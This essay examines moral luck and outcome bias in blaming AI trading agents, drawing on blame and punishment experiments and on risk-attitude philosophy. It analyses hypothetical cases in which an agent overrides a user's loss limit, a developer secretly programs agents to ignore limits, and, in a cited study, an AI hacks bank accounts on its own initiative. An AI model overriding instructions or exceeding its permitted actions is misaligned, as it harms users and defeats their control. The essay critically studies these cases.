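In case C, a decent developer would contact the user who lost $3,000 before she complained, and might help her with costs that no rule requires it to cover, such as the late fee on the apartment. A company can't feel distress as a person can, so it would have to show this attitude through its policies and the conduct of its staff. Praising companies for this also risks treating what they owe as a favor. For example, if the developer owes her a refund because it broke a promise to enforce her limit, it would be misleading to call the refund a "goodwill payment".

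### Fault, explanation and repair

The arguments against resultant luck seem stronger overall, at least for fault. The two brokers were equally wrong to buy R, and the bold user was equally reasonable whether she won or lost. Results can still affect what people owe each other afterwards.

The duty to explain depends partly on the result. The developer in case A has no breach to explain, but the developer in case C owes both users an explanation, because each needs to know that the agent may ignore her limit. The user who made $4,000 arguably needs it more, since a loss would have alerted her and a profit may persuade her to trust the agent with more money. The user who lost $3,000 can also expect the developer to acknowledge the harm, which strict answerability would require even of a developer that wasn't at fault. *Agent-Regret, Accidents, and Respect* argues for finding ways to respond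 to faultless harm without blame, and suggests that tort law and restorative justice, in which the people involved in a harm work out how to respond to it, may help.

Repair depends more directly on the result, because there is no loss to repair if R pays $14,000. This looks unfair when two developers are equally careless but one happens to face large claims and the other faces none. Enoch argues in *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice* that if there is no moral luck, there should be no legal luck either.

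A shared fund could remove most of the luck for developers and still compensate the users who lose. Suppose every developer pays into the fund each time its agent breaks a limit by taking R, whatever the result. If the users would otherwise have kept their money in cash, each payment would be $1,200, the average cost of covering R's losses. At a breach rate of 2%, about 20 breaches in 1,000 trades would bring in $24,000, enough to repay the eight or so users who lose $3,000 each. Two equally careless developers would pay the same for the same number of breaches, and each user would get back what she had lost. So a user's compensation can depend on the result even if the developer's burden doesn't. The fund would need a reserve for bad years, and someone would have to detect the breaches that made money.

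### When a loss is evidence of a bad decision

We knew exactly what the brokers did and what the odds were, but in real life we usually don't, so a bad result may be evidence that the decision was bad. Wolf notes that when a patient falls into a coma, we suspect the doctor of cutting corners. Enoch and Marmor say that an accident is some evidence of recklessness. Judging people by results can therefore be sensible even if results never make anyone more blameworthy, because they help us find out how blameworthy people already were.

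Suppose a user doesn't know how good her trading agent is. If it is sound, its trades lose 40% of the time, and if it is faulty, they lose 70% of the time. Before it makes any trades, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is faulty. Bayes' rule tells her how to update this. She takes the odds that it is faulty, 0.1 to 0.9, and multiplies them by how much more likely a loss is with a faulty agent than with a sound one. After one loss, the odds are

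$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.7}{0.4} \approx 0.19$$

which is a probability of about 16%. The loss should make her slightly more suspicious. If the agent loses ten trades out of ten, and the results are independent, the odds become

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.4}\right)^{10} \approx 30$$

or a probability of about 97%. She should stop the agent and ask the developer what is wrong.

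She also has to count the wins. Ten losses in 25 trades is what she should expect from a sound agent. A faulty agent is half as likely as a sound one to win each trade, so the 15 wins outweigh the ten losses as evidence, and the probability that the agent is faulty falls below 0.1%. If all ten losses came from the same market crash, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

How the losing account came to light also matters. Among 100,000 users with sound agents who each made ten trades, about ten would lose every time by chance if their results were independent. A journalist who searched all the accounts for the worst run could write an alarming story about an agent that was sound. The developer can more easily check whether chance explains such a run because it can see the total across its users.

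When everyone knows the odds, the result is no evidence of how carefully the user chose. In case A, R had a 40% chance of losing whether she had thought hard about her limit or picked it carelessly. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 0.4/0.4, or 1, so the loss doesn't change the odds that she was careless. Anyone judging whether she chose well has to look at her savings, her plans and what she understood when she gave the instruction.

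In case C, the breach is evidence and the loss is not. Suppose the developer claims that its agent breaks loss limits in 1 trade out of 10,000, and the user thinks there is a 5% chance that the true rate is 2%. If the agent breaks her limit on its first trade, the odds that the true rate is 2% become

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.02}{0.0001} \approx 10.5$$

which is a probability of about 91%. She should draw the same conclusion whether R then pays $7,000 or $14,000. But users are much more likely to report a breach that cost them money. If only those who lose complain, a developer that relies on complaints will hear about eight of the 20 breaches in every 1,000 trades, so it should check the agent's orders against each user's limit before anyone knows how the trades turned out.

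## How people assign blame after bad luck

Experiments can show whether people assign more blame to the broker whose client lost $3,000 than to his lucky colleague, and whether they do so because they think results matter or because they have made a mistake. Experiments can't settle whether he deserves more blame.

### Judging one result or two

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey introduced the term "outcome bias" in 1988. They found the bias in a variety of hypothetical decisions, according to Brownback and Kuhn's *Understanding Outcome Bias* (2019). It affected people with no stake in the result, and it persisted even after the researchers had assured them that the outcome carried no useful information. What had happened to a patient also affected how competent people expected the doctor to be in future.

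Outcome bias can count against cautious decisions as well as risky ones. Baron and Hershey's participants blamed people for a risky choice that turned out badly, and for a safe choice when the risky one would have paid more. A broker choosing between a risky and a safe option could therefore be criticized for either choice, depending on how the risky option turned out.

People can still take a bad result as evidence of a mistake, whatever the researchers tell them. Showing them both outcomes is a better test of whether they think luck itself matters. In a 2019 paper, the philosophers Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery presented the lucky and the unlucky case side by side, and most people judged the two agents equally wrong and equally to blame.

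This finding supports Nagel's view that judging by results looks irrational on reflection. It isn't conclusive, because people who see two nearly identical stories may guess that the researchers are testing their consistency. People also rarely see both versions of events outside experiments. For example, the cautious user with $7,000 left doesn't see the version in which she has $14,000.

### Punishing bad luck when effort is visible

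Brownback and Kuhn tested whether people would spend their own money to punish bad luck. One participant, the principal, started with $7 and one winning number on a six-sided die, and would win $6 if the die landed on a winning number. Another participant, the agent, had $13 and could buy her up to four more winning numbers at 50 cents each. After seeing how many he had bought and how the die had landed, she could take up to $4 from him, paying 25 cents for each dollar she took.

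The number of purchases showed exactly how much effort the agent had made, so the roll added no information about him, but it still had a large effect on his punishment. Across 429 decisions by 33 principals, each number the agent bought reduced his punishment by 36 cents on average, while a lucky roll reduced it by 67 cents. An unlucky roll therefore increased his punishment about as much as buying two fewer numbers, a difference Brownback and Kuhn put at 1.4 standard deviations of effort.

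In another version, principals set the punishment before they learned the result of the roll. Each number the agent bought then reduced the punishment by 57 cents, compared with 36 cents when principals saw the result first. This suggests that seeing the result had distracted them from the agent's effort, but the evidence is weaker than for the bias itself because the difference could be due to chance.

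Punishing agents who had already bought all four numbers was also counterproductive, because a dollar of punishment led them to buy fewer in the next round. The same punishment led agents who had bought fewer than four to buy slightly more.

To test whether principals were biased because they were taking out their disappointment on the agent, Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online who had no stake in the roll but could pay to punish the agent. These people were just as biased as the principals, relative to how strongly they responded to effort, so disappointment over lost money can't explain their bias.

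Brownback and Kuhn think people punish unlucky agents more partly because they hold mistaken beliefs about them. They showed 100 other people a single round and paid them for accurately guessing how many numbers the agent bought on average over the whole experiment. The guesses were 0.16 of a number higher when the roll had been lucky, as if luck were evidence of the agent's character. But luck changed the guesses only as much as a 0.25 standard deviation change in effort did, while it changed punishment as much as a 1.4 standard deviation change did, so the mistaken belief probably explains a small part of the extra punishment. Habit may explain some of the rest, since Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini suggest that people respond as they would in more familiar situations, where a bad result often does mean poor effort.

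People didn't try very hard to avoid the bias. In a version where principals could keep the roll hidden until they had decided, nearly 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked even when it cost 25 cents. Agents understood the effect better. When they controlled what the principal saw, they revealed 85% of lucky rolls but only 46% of unlucky ones. A company that decides which of its trading agent's results to publicize has a similar incentive.

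The stakes were small and most of the principals and agents were students, so the effect may not be the same size when someone's savings are at risk. The experiment also measured punishment, and as Enoch and Marmor would point out, a principal could punish the unlucky agent more without thinking him more blameworthy. The guesses are harder to defend this way, because they were supposed to be about what the agent had done.

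### Clients who had said how much risk they wanted

Brownback and Kuhn's agents chose how much effort to put in, but the user of a trading agent cares more about whether it took the risk she asked for. Three experiments with about 500 students in total come closer to her situation. Each client first chose between a low-risk and a high-risk gamble with the same expected value. A decision-maker then learned her preference and chose between two similar gambles on her behalf. After seeing the result, the client rated the decision-maker from 1 to 7.

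In the first two experiments, clients could see which gamble their decision-maker had chosen and how it turned out. In the second, clients' ratings also determined the decision-maker's pay. Some clients could compare their results with those of other clients, but this gave them no information about how well their own decision-maker had chosen. The table shows the average ratings.

| Condition | He followed her preference | He did not | Above-average result | Below-average result |
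|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings didn't affect pay | 5.17 | 4.02 | 5.63 | 3.91 |
| Ratings affected pay | 4.72 | 4.34 | 5.47 | 3.69 |
| Ratings affected pay and clients saw others' results | 4.42 | 4.28 | 5.69 | 3.05 |

When ratings had no effect on pay, clients gave decision-makers substantial credit for following their preference and even more for a good result. When money was involved, the credit for following the preference nearly disappeared. The first experiment was online and the second was in a laboratory, so money may not be the only reason for the difference.

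The ratings influenced what decision-makers did. In the first experiment, they followed the client's preference 75.7% of the time when she would rate them and 66.7% when she would not, so even biased ratings can be better than none. In the second, they followed it 76.1% of the time when clients saw only their own results and 56.5% when clients could compare results. When the decision-maker preferred the other gamble, the corresponding figures were 70.2% and 38.6%.

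The data only partly support the conclusion that judging by results drove decision-makers away from what their clients wanted. Decision-makers were more likely to follow the preference if earlier clients had rewarded them for doing so, and clients who could compare results rewarded it less. But in the first experiment, decision-makers followed their clients' preferences less often when clients could compare results, even though comparison hardly changed the ratings. Comparison must have affected the decisions in some other way too, perhaps by encouraging decision-makers to compete for the highest result.

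In the third experiment, clients saw the payoff but not which gamble had been chosen for them. The low-risk gamble usually paid close to the average, so clients who had asked for low risk should have taken a very high payoff as a sign that the person choosing for them had ignored their request. Instead, they gave their best ratings to the highest payoffs, just as clients who wanted high risk did.

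The cautious user in the lucky version of case C could easily make the same mistake and give the agent five stars. But if R and S were the only options, a balance of $14,000 proves that the agent broke her limit, because S never pays more than $10,300.

### When judging by results rewards the worse choice

Outcome bias can also give an adviser a reason to choose an option that no client should want. Suppose the market is equally likely to fall, stay flat or rise, and the adviser must choose between two funds with the following profits.

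| Market | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | $1,000 | $1,900 |
| Stays flat | $2,000 | $2,900 |
| Rises | $3,000 | $900 |

An adviser is choosing between two funds for a client, and three market conditions are equally likely. Fund A's worst, middle and best profits are each $100 higher than Fund B's, so A is better for both bold and cautious clients. But B earns more than A in two of the three markets. If the client pays a bonus whenever the chosen fund beats the other one, the adviser will earn it two-thirds of the time by choosing B and only one-third of the time by choosing A.

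The economist Moritz Loewenfeld ran an experiment with this structure, reported in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (2024). Principals could see which lottery the agent had chosen, but they still tended to reward him when it paid more than the other one. In effect, they were paying agents to choose the worse lottery. Most agents expected this, but only the more strategically sophisticated ones tended to act on it.

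Statistical modeling of the bonuses suggested that each principal was either completely biased, judging only by results, or not biased at all, ignoring luck entirely. If that is right, an average such as Brownback and Kuhn's 67 cents may describe few people.

Loewenfeld ran another experiment in March 2025, aiming for 880 participants. In some conditions, the same principal and agent would meet repeatedly, so that a principal's bonuses could influence the agent's later choices. The trial registry entry, *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3* (Loewenfeld, 2025), listed no results when it was last updated in February 2026.

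An AI agent might not need to think strategically to end up choosing Fund B. If a developer trains it on ratings that users give after they know the results, training will tend to strengthen whichever choices earned good ratings. The developer could avoid this by asking users to rate each trade before they know its result, or by scoring the agent on the odds.

### Whether people judge machines by results

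In all these experiments, people judged other people. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared judgments of a human, a company and a robot, each called Jarvis. Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. In one version, the season is dry and many people become seriously ill. In the other, heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody is harmed. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't.

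The 513 participants left after exclusions each read one of the 12 combinations and rated from 1 to 7 how much blame Jarvis deserved. Whether Jarvis knew mattered by far the most. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less.

Surprisingly, participants blamed the robot less when people became ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call an inverse outcome effect. Participants blamed the human and the company more after a bad outcome, at least when Jarvis didn't know about the pollution. When Jarvis did know, the outcome made no significant difference to how much they blamed the human or the company.

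Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may hold back from blaming a robot that causes serious harm because they want to find a human who is really responsible. If nothing bad has happened, there is less need to look for anyone else. They also suggest that people may use blame to teach, correcting the robot after a near miss but turning to the humans behind it after a disaster.

These explanations are speculative, since participants couldn't assign blame to anyone except Jarvis. Each of the 12 groups had only about 43 people. The drop in blame was just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047) and not quite when it didn't (*p* = 0.078). Stuart and Kneer had not predicted the effect, and they think it may not appear for financial harm. It would therefore be unwise to assume that users will blame a trading agent less when its gamble loses $3,000 than when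 it wins.

If people really do blame robots less for causing harm than for narrowly avoiding it, blame would be a poor way to teach machines. Stuart and Kneer worry that a robot that learned from people's reactions could learn to prefer harmful risks.

### The AI's autonomy and the developer

In most disputes about an AI agent, people other than the AI could also be blamed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies in which participants could blame an AI system, a user called Henry Brown, or both. In most versions of the scenario, the AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts and causes millions of dollars in losses. Participants in Britain and the United States rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less.

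In the first study, Henry asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and it decides on its own to hack the accounts. The 50 participants blamed the AI much more than they blamed Henry. They also thought the AI did more to cause the losses and was better able to foresee them.

The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided. In one version, Henry told it to break into the accounts. In another, he asked only for money, and the AI chose the method. In the third, he told it only about his political ambitions, and the AI chose the goal as well, concluding that money would increase its own influence.

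The third study, with 160 participants, reversed the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and Henry did the hacking. When the AI told him to hack the accounts, participants blamed him more than the AI, as they had when he gave that order. When it asked only for money, they put almost all the blame on him.

In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the developer and analyzed answers from 159 people. In the version where Henry orders the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the method, the developer hadn't done enough safety testing, and Henry went grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised.

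The fifth study, with 160 participants, left out the developer and described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The table gives the average blame in all five studies, rounded to whole numbers.

| Study | What happened | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI chose to hack | 45 | 78 | – |
| 2 | Henry ordered the hack | 87 | 47 | – |
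| 2 | AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| 2 | AI chose the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | – |
| 3 | AI ordered Henry to hack | 87 | 57 | – |
| 3 | AI asked for money, Henry chose to hack | 94 | 26 | – |
| 4 | Henry ordered the hack, developer ignored its tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| 4 | AI chose to hack, developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| 5 | Henry ordered the hack | 93 | Model 48, tool 50 | – |
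| 5 | AI chose to hack | 28 | Model 70, tool 79 | – |

Letting the AI choose the method greatly reduced the blame on Henry, but letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. Participants still put his blame at 49 when he had asked for nothing, which is hard to justify by any of the standards of fault considered so far. A cautious user whose agent breaks her limit might also get some blame just for being involved.

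When the AI chose the method, naming the developer reduced the blame on Henry from 50 to 36, even though the new story gave him the extra fault of leaving the AI unsupervised. Blame on the AI fell only slightly, and that drop could easily be due to chance. When Henry had ordered the hack himself, naming the developer didn't reduce his blame.

The reduction in Henry's blame is somewhat uncertain. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if naming the developer had no effect, and the data don't reliably show that Henry's blame fell by more than the AI's. Carro and Lagnado also compared groups recruited for two different studies, and participants were 46 years old on average in the fourth study and 38 in the second.

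The fifth study makes it harder to attribute the drop in blame on Henry to the developer's fault. Describing the AI as two parts reduced that blame further, from 50 to 28, without adding another person or any new wrongdoing. People may simply divide responsibility among however many parts a story has. A company could take advantage of this by describing its agent as a long chain of models, tools and suppliers, though the study didn't test whether that would protect a developer.

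Participants blamed the developer about as much for ignoring its test results, which is close to recklessness, as for testing too little, which is close to negligence. Many philosophers and lawyers would consider ignoring the results worse. But Henry was a criminal in only one of the two stories, so the comparison doesn't show that people consider the two faults equally bad.

These results cast some doubt on Stuart and Kneer's suggestion that people judge a robot leniently in order to find a responsible human. Participants still gave the AI 68 out of 100 when they could also blame a developer. The test is indirect because every version of the story ends in harm, so participants never judge a hacking attempt that failed by luck.

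In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. If that holds outside the laboratory, it gives people a reason to hand unpleasant decisions to AI agents even when the agents decide no better than they would.

### What these judgments show about desert

An average rating of 74 for the AI doesn't show that it has the understanding that Semler thinks blame requires. Most people once thought that whole families should suffer for one member's crime, but a survey at the time wouldn't have shown that the relatives deserved it.

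Participants may well have meant literally what they said about the machines, though they could still be wrong about what robots know. Stuart and Kneer let people choose between saying that Jarvis "knew" about the pollution and more cautious wordings, such as "had information" about it. People were no more inclined to choose the cautious wording for the robot than for the human.

Stuart and Kneer reply that blame is a social practice, so if enough people blame machines, this will eventually matter morally and legally. It would certainly matter to how we design machines and write laws. But widespread blame of machines wouldn't make people any less responsible, just as a bridge's engineers would be no less responsible for its collapse if a whole town blamed the bridge.

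Experiments can do more to test arguments that start from how people judge, such as Nagel's case for moral luck. The results weaken his case. If most people treat the lucky and unlucky agents alike when they compare them, then blaming the unlucky agent more is less firmly part of our moral thinking than Nagel supposed. The guesses in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment also show that people sometimes mistakenly infer character from the roll of a die.

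A defender of moral luck can reply that this error seems too small to explain all the extra punishment. The principals who chose to look at the roll may have believed that the result mattered to what the agent deserved. The experiments also leave Hartman's argument largely unaffected, because it starts from the claim that luck in a person's circumstances can change how blameworthy she is. They therefore weaken the case for resultant luck but do not refute it.

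### Who is likely to get the blame

The findings can help predict how disputes will go. In case A, the bold user told the agent how much it could lose, so other people will probably blame her more than the agent for the $3,000 loss. She may see it differently, since clients in the rating experiments gave decision-makers lower ratings after bad results even when the decision-makers had followed instructions. Developers can therefore expect complaints even from users whose agents took the risk they asked for.

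In the unlucky version of case C, people will probably put most of the blame on the agent and the developer, especially if the developer skipped its tests. This prediction is less certain because Henry's request harmed strangers, while the cautious user lost her own money and had forbidden the gamble. People might sympathize with her more than with Henry, or think she should have known better than to trust the agent.

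The lucky version of C will probably produce little blame for anyone, and the developer has every reason to show off the $14,000.

A complaints panel could reduce the bias by deciding whether the agent exceeded its instructions before the members learn what happened to the price of R. The panel's rules would have to require this order, because most people don't choose it themselves. When Brownback and Kuhn let people with no stake in the roll choose, 72% looked at the result before deciding on the punishment.

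## Whether overriding the user deserves more blame than obeying

Case A and the unlucky version of case C both end in a $3,000 loss. The bold user had agreed to risk losing that much, but the cautious user had forbidden the risk. Most people would probably say the cautious user has more to complain about, but she could be making either of two complaints.

The user can make two complaints. The first is that the agent wronged her by buying R at all, whatever happened afterwards. The second is that somebody else should answer for the $3,000 loss, which she would have had to bear herself if the agent had been following her instructions. In the lucky version of C, she can still make the first complaint but not the second, because she has lost nothing.

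Even when a user loses money, she can have a complaint about the agent's disobedience without having one about the loss. Suppose she forbids tobacco shares, and the agent buys some anyway. The whole market then falls, and she loses 5%, as she would have on any share she had allowed. Since the disobedience did not add to her loss, it would be odd to ask the developer for the 5%. In case C, by contrast, the user set her limit to prevent large losses, and S could not have cost her more than $1,000. The override therefore caused the kind of loss that her instruction was meant to prevent.

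Given that connection, there is a good case that whoever is responsible for the override should bear the loss, because the cautious user, unlike the bold one, had turned the gamble down. The developer can still be equally at fault whether R wins or loses.

### Whose attitude to risk should govern

It is not obvious that overriding the user is always wrong, because decision theorists disagree about whose attitude to risk should govern a choice made for someone else. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) examines three views. On the deferential view, the agent copies the user's attitude. On the permissive view, it may use any reasonable attitude. On the required view, it must use the same attitude for everybody, which might be risk neutrality or the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

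The table shows what these views imply in the four cases if both users' attitudes are reasonable and nobody has promised to follow their instructions.

| View | A: obeys, takes R | B: obeys, takes S | C: overrides, takes R | D: overrides, takes S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Permissive | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Required: risk-neutral | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
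| Required: cautious | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |

The deferential view is the only one on which both overrides are wrong and neither act of obedience is. If agents must be risk-neutral, the agent in case C was right to buy R, which has the higher expected value, and the agent in case B was wrong to obey.

Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, defends deferring to patients' attitudes to risk with two arguments that doctors already accept about patients' other values. First, respecting a patient's autonomy means trying to make the choice she would have made, which depends partly on her attitude to risk. Second, doctors should do what is good for her, and her preferences are either part of what is good for her or good evidence of it. Both arguments seem to apply just as well to the cautious user's savings.

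The philosopher Luc Bovens disagrees. According to Thoma, he thinks it reasonable to choose more conservatively for other people than they would for themselves, because we feel responsible if things go badly for them. Thoma replies that if this leaves the attitude to risk up to the chooser, it isn't clear why the chooser may be more cautious but not more daring. Even if Bovens is right, his argument could excuse the agent in case D but not the one in case C.

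Buchak defends a required attitude to risk only for cases where the other person's own attitude is unknown, so her argument doesn't cover the cautious user, who had stated hers. The way people ordinarily choose for others doesn't clearly support any of the views. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that what people choose for others has little to do with what they predict those others would choose. People were sometimes more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves, and sometimes less.

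Most of this dispute is about people who must choose without instructions, such as a doctor with an unconscious patient. Thoma thinks a proxy who receives concrete instructions is in a different position, because accepting the role appears to create an obligation to follow them. So even someone who holds the permissive view can condemn the override in case C. A decorator may be free to pick any tasteful color for a client who has expressed no preference, but not after agreeing to paint the walls white.

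### Choosing for someone who would have refused

A choice made for others can also be wrong when they have given no instruction. *What we together risk* (2021), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, describes the author and his friend Alex caught in mist and heavy rain on a mountain on the Isle of Skye. They agree about how good it would be to reach the summit, how bad an injury would be and how likely each is, but the author wants to turn back and Alex wants to go on. They talked it over and went down. The post then imagines them roped together, with Alex leading and no chance to talk. The author thinks Alex should descend, and that going on would be wrong even if they reached the summit unharmed.

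On this view, overriding someone wrongs them whatever happens. But the author doesn't think the more cautious person must always get their way. In another example, a couple can stay in Bristol, which they know they will enjoy, or move to Paris, which might be much better or somewhat worse. If one partner has to decide for both, either choice seems permissible, even though the other would prefer to stay. The author suggests that the cases differ because exposing someone to a risk of harm requires their consent, and a fall on the mountain could cause injury, while a disappointing year in Paris would not.

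For this to work, harm has to mean ending up below some threshold, not merely worse off. Whether R risks harm then depends on the user's finances. Losing $3,000 might harm somebody saving for a deposit on an apartment, but probably not a millionaire. A millionaire who sets a 10% limit can still complain if her agent buys R, because the agent accepted her instruction, but her complaint is less serious.

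The author also doubts that consent is the full explanation. Suppose 4.5 million people in a community of five million want to replace their coal plants with nuclear ones, but the rest refuse to accept the risk of an accident. It seems acceptable to build the plants anyway, but strictly requiring consent would forbid it. Trading agents rarely raise this problem, because the developer can let bold users' agents buy R and cautious users' agents buy S without overruling anyone.

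### Whether a lucky user has lost anything

If the risky option R pays $14,000, the cautious user has more money than the safe option S could have given her. Whether she has still lost something depends on whether she valued caution only as a way to make money or also for its own sake. The same is true of the client whose adviser secretly gambled her retirement savings.

Thoma explains that decision theorists disagree about whether attitudes to risk concern a person's means or her ends. Buchak thinks they concern means, that is, how a person goes about getting what she wants. Stefansson and Bradley think they are desires about chances themselves, and Weirich allows that a person can dislike riskiness for its own sake.

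Buchak's formula can show how much the cautious user might have lost. With *r(p) = p²*, R was worth the same to her as a certain $9,520, and S the same as about $10,173. So when the agent bought R instead of S, she was worse off by her own standards by

$$10{,}173 - 9{,}520 = \$653$$

Someone who thinks safety matters in itself could say that the override deprived the user of something worth about $653. She might still be better off overall, because R paid her $3,700 more than S probably would have. On Buchak's own interpretation, the $653 only measures how unattractive R was as a way of making money, so once R has paid, she has lost nothing.

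The cautious user may not have suffered any anxiety, because she may not have heard about R until it had turned out well. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention that a risk-averse person may dislike the distress of taking risks, but that doesn't apply to a user who didn't know about the risk. Anyone who thinks she still lost something has to say that the exposure to risk was bad for her even though she was unaware of it. Some people would agree. A father who learns that a babysitter drove his daughter home without a seat belt will be upset even if she arrived safely. But he may be upset because he can no longer trust the babysitter, so the example doesn't prove that the exposure itself was bad for his daughter.

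An agent that overrides the user can wrong her even if she loses nothing. If a neighbor takes your car without asking and returns it with a full tank, you are better off, but it was still your decision whether to lend it. A critic could reply that we don't have to respect every habit a person has when pursuing her goals. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the left of two identical heads of lettuce. Buying her the one on the right would hardly be disrespectful. Similarly, as Makins points out, some patients make decisions by listing pros and cons, but a doctor choosing for them doesn't have to write a list. If caution is just another such habit, it is hard to see why an agent should copy it.

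Makins answers that people can care about their own attitudes to risk, even if those attitudes are only a means to an end, so we should defer to the attitudes that a person endorses on reflection. But Thoma notes that a cautious person might be happy for someone more daring to act for her. The cautious user could have left the limit blank if she felt that way. Her setting it is good evidence that she wanted the agent to apply it to her money.

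So the agent wronged her, or at least its developer did, even in the lucky version of C. The seriousness of the wrong depends on the size of the breach and the reason for it. An investment that could lose 10.1% would also break her limit, but R could lose three times as much as she allowed. A developer that secretly programs its agent to ignore limits it considers too low has also deceived every user who sets a limit. That is much worse than an occasional breach by an agent whose developer tested it carefully.

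### Clients who forgive a lucky override

Three investment experiments suggest that clients care more about the result of a gamble than about whether the agent obeyed them. If they cared mainly about obedience, they would object to a forbidden gamble whether it won or lost.

The first took place in Tilburg, in the Netherlands, with 67 pairs of students who each played five rounds. In every round, one student (the principal) owned 100 points, and the other (the agent) decided how many to put into a risky asset. The asset had a one-in-three chance of earning 250% and otherwise lost everything invested, for an expected return of about 17%. The principal could then reward the agent with up to 100 points from a separate fund.

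| What the principal saw before choosing the reward | Average reward after good luck | Average reward after bad luck |
|---|---|---|
| The investment and its result | 28.78 | 10.54 |
| The investment only | 18.72 | 18.94 |

Principals who saw the results rewarded agents almost three times as much after good luck as after bad, even though they knew exactly what the agent had decided. After a success, each extra point the agent had risked raised the reward by about 0.46 points. After a failure, the amount risked made no clear difference to the reward, so an agent who had risked little got no credit for limiting the damage.

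Principals may simply have wanted to share their winnings. The second experiment avoided this by asking 297 people in the United States to imagine an adviser investing $10,000 for them. The adviser put either $1,500 or $8,500 into the same risky asset. On a scale from 1 to 7, all participants rated their satisfaction with the decision, and those who learned the result also rated their satisfaction with the outcome.

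When no result was given, people rated the careful decision to invest a smaller amount 4.39 on average, and the reckless decision to invest a larger amount 2.39. Good luck raised both ratings substantially. Bad luck lowered them less, and the drop for the smaller investment could have been due to chance.

The third experiment, with 324 participants in Heidelberg, is closest to case C because clients first said what they wanted. They chose one of five strategies, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth", after indicating what share of a person's wealth each strategy would put at risk. An agent who knew the client's choice then decided how much of €10 to invest. After seeing the investment and its result, the client sent the agent one of four messages, from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied" with the decision.

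On a scale where zero is neutral, agents who followed the request but lost money scored 0.6 on average. Agents who ignored it and made money scored significantly higher, at 1.1. Those who ignored it and lost money scored −0.2, which was not significantly below neutral. Obedience significantly affected satisfaction only when the investment failed.

These clients behaved as if disobedience mattered mainly when they lost money. They may have seen their chosen strategy as only a way to make money, so a lucky override still gave them what they wanted. But that can't explain the second experiment, where people rated a decision differently depending on its result, even though the researchers had asked about the decision and the result separately. Outcome bias probably explains at least some of the clients' willingness to forgive a lucky override.

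The third experiment's results could also have other explanations. A client who asked for "growth" could assume the agent had misunderstood the word in good faith, whereas a 10% limit is much harder to misunderstand. Agents who invested too little also counted as ignoring the request, so not all of the disobedience was reckless. And a client can be satisfied with a decision but still think the agent had no right to make it.

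### What makes agents keep to a limit

If clients forgive agents who override them and get lucky, agents have less reason to obey. In *Fostering the Best Execution Regime*, Casal, Ploner and Sproten (2014) tested what would make agents obey when they could earn more by disobeying. They divided 192 students in Nuremberg into pairs. One student in each pair, the principal, had 300 units of money and told the other, the agent, how much to invest in each of four gambles. The agent could invest up to 200 units in each gamble and earned half a unit for every unit invested, whether the gamble won or lost.

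The worst gamble had a 75% chance of losing the whole stake and a 25% chance of returning two and a half times the stake, so its expected return was −37.5%. Principals asked for small investments in it, but most agents invested far more. The table gives the averages.

| What the principal could do afterwards | Amount requested | Amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| See which gamble it was and fine the agent | 21.2 | 25.4 |
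| See which gamble it was and express disapproval | 27.3 | 100.5 |
| Fine the agent without knowing which gamble it was | 25.6 | 88.3 |
| Express disapproval without knowing which gamble it was | 28.8 | 108.3 |

All principals saw how much the agent had invested and whether the investment had paid off. But they could compare the amount with their request only if they also knew which gamble it was. Across the four gambles, agents came close to following instructions only when principals could both make that comparison and impose a fine.

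The threat of a fine seems to have been enough, because 88% of principals in that group didn't impose one. Fines were also costly for principals. The results again influenced how principals responded, with both fines and disapproval less likely after a successful investment, whether or not principals knew which gamble it was. Those who knew were more likely to respond when the agent had gone further beyond their request. With only 24 pairs in each group, these findings about punishment are less certain than the large differences in investment.

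A trading agent doesn't earn wages or fear fines as the students did, but its developer can, especially a developer that earns a fee on every trade. To get a similar effect, the app could show each order next to the user's limit, and the developer could owe a fixed payment for every breach. The payment would have to be automatic, because a user who has just made $4,000 is unlikely to demand it.

### Blame for a wrongful intervention

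Studies of self-driving cars compare humans and machines that wrongly override each other. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in cars with two drivers, each of which could be a human or a machine. The main driver controls the car, and the second is supposed to step in if the main driver makes a mistake. The researchers call it a bad intervention when the main driver is on a safe course but the second driver swerves and kills a pedestrian.

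Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings. In the first study, with 786 participants, a machine that had made no mistake received a combined rating of about 19. Wrongly intervening added about 64 points. Whether the driver was a human or a machine changed the rating by only about two points, which was not statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. A second study, with 382 participants, produced similar results.

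In a third study, both options would kill someone, and the mistake was to hit five pedestrians instead of one. That mistake added only about 12 points. So participants condemned intervention itself much less than turning a safe situation into a fatal one. This fits the complaint about case C, where obeying would have prevented the user's $3,000 loss.

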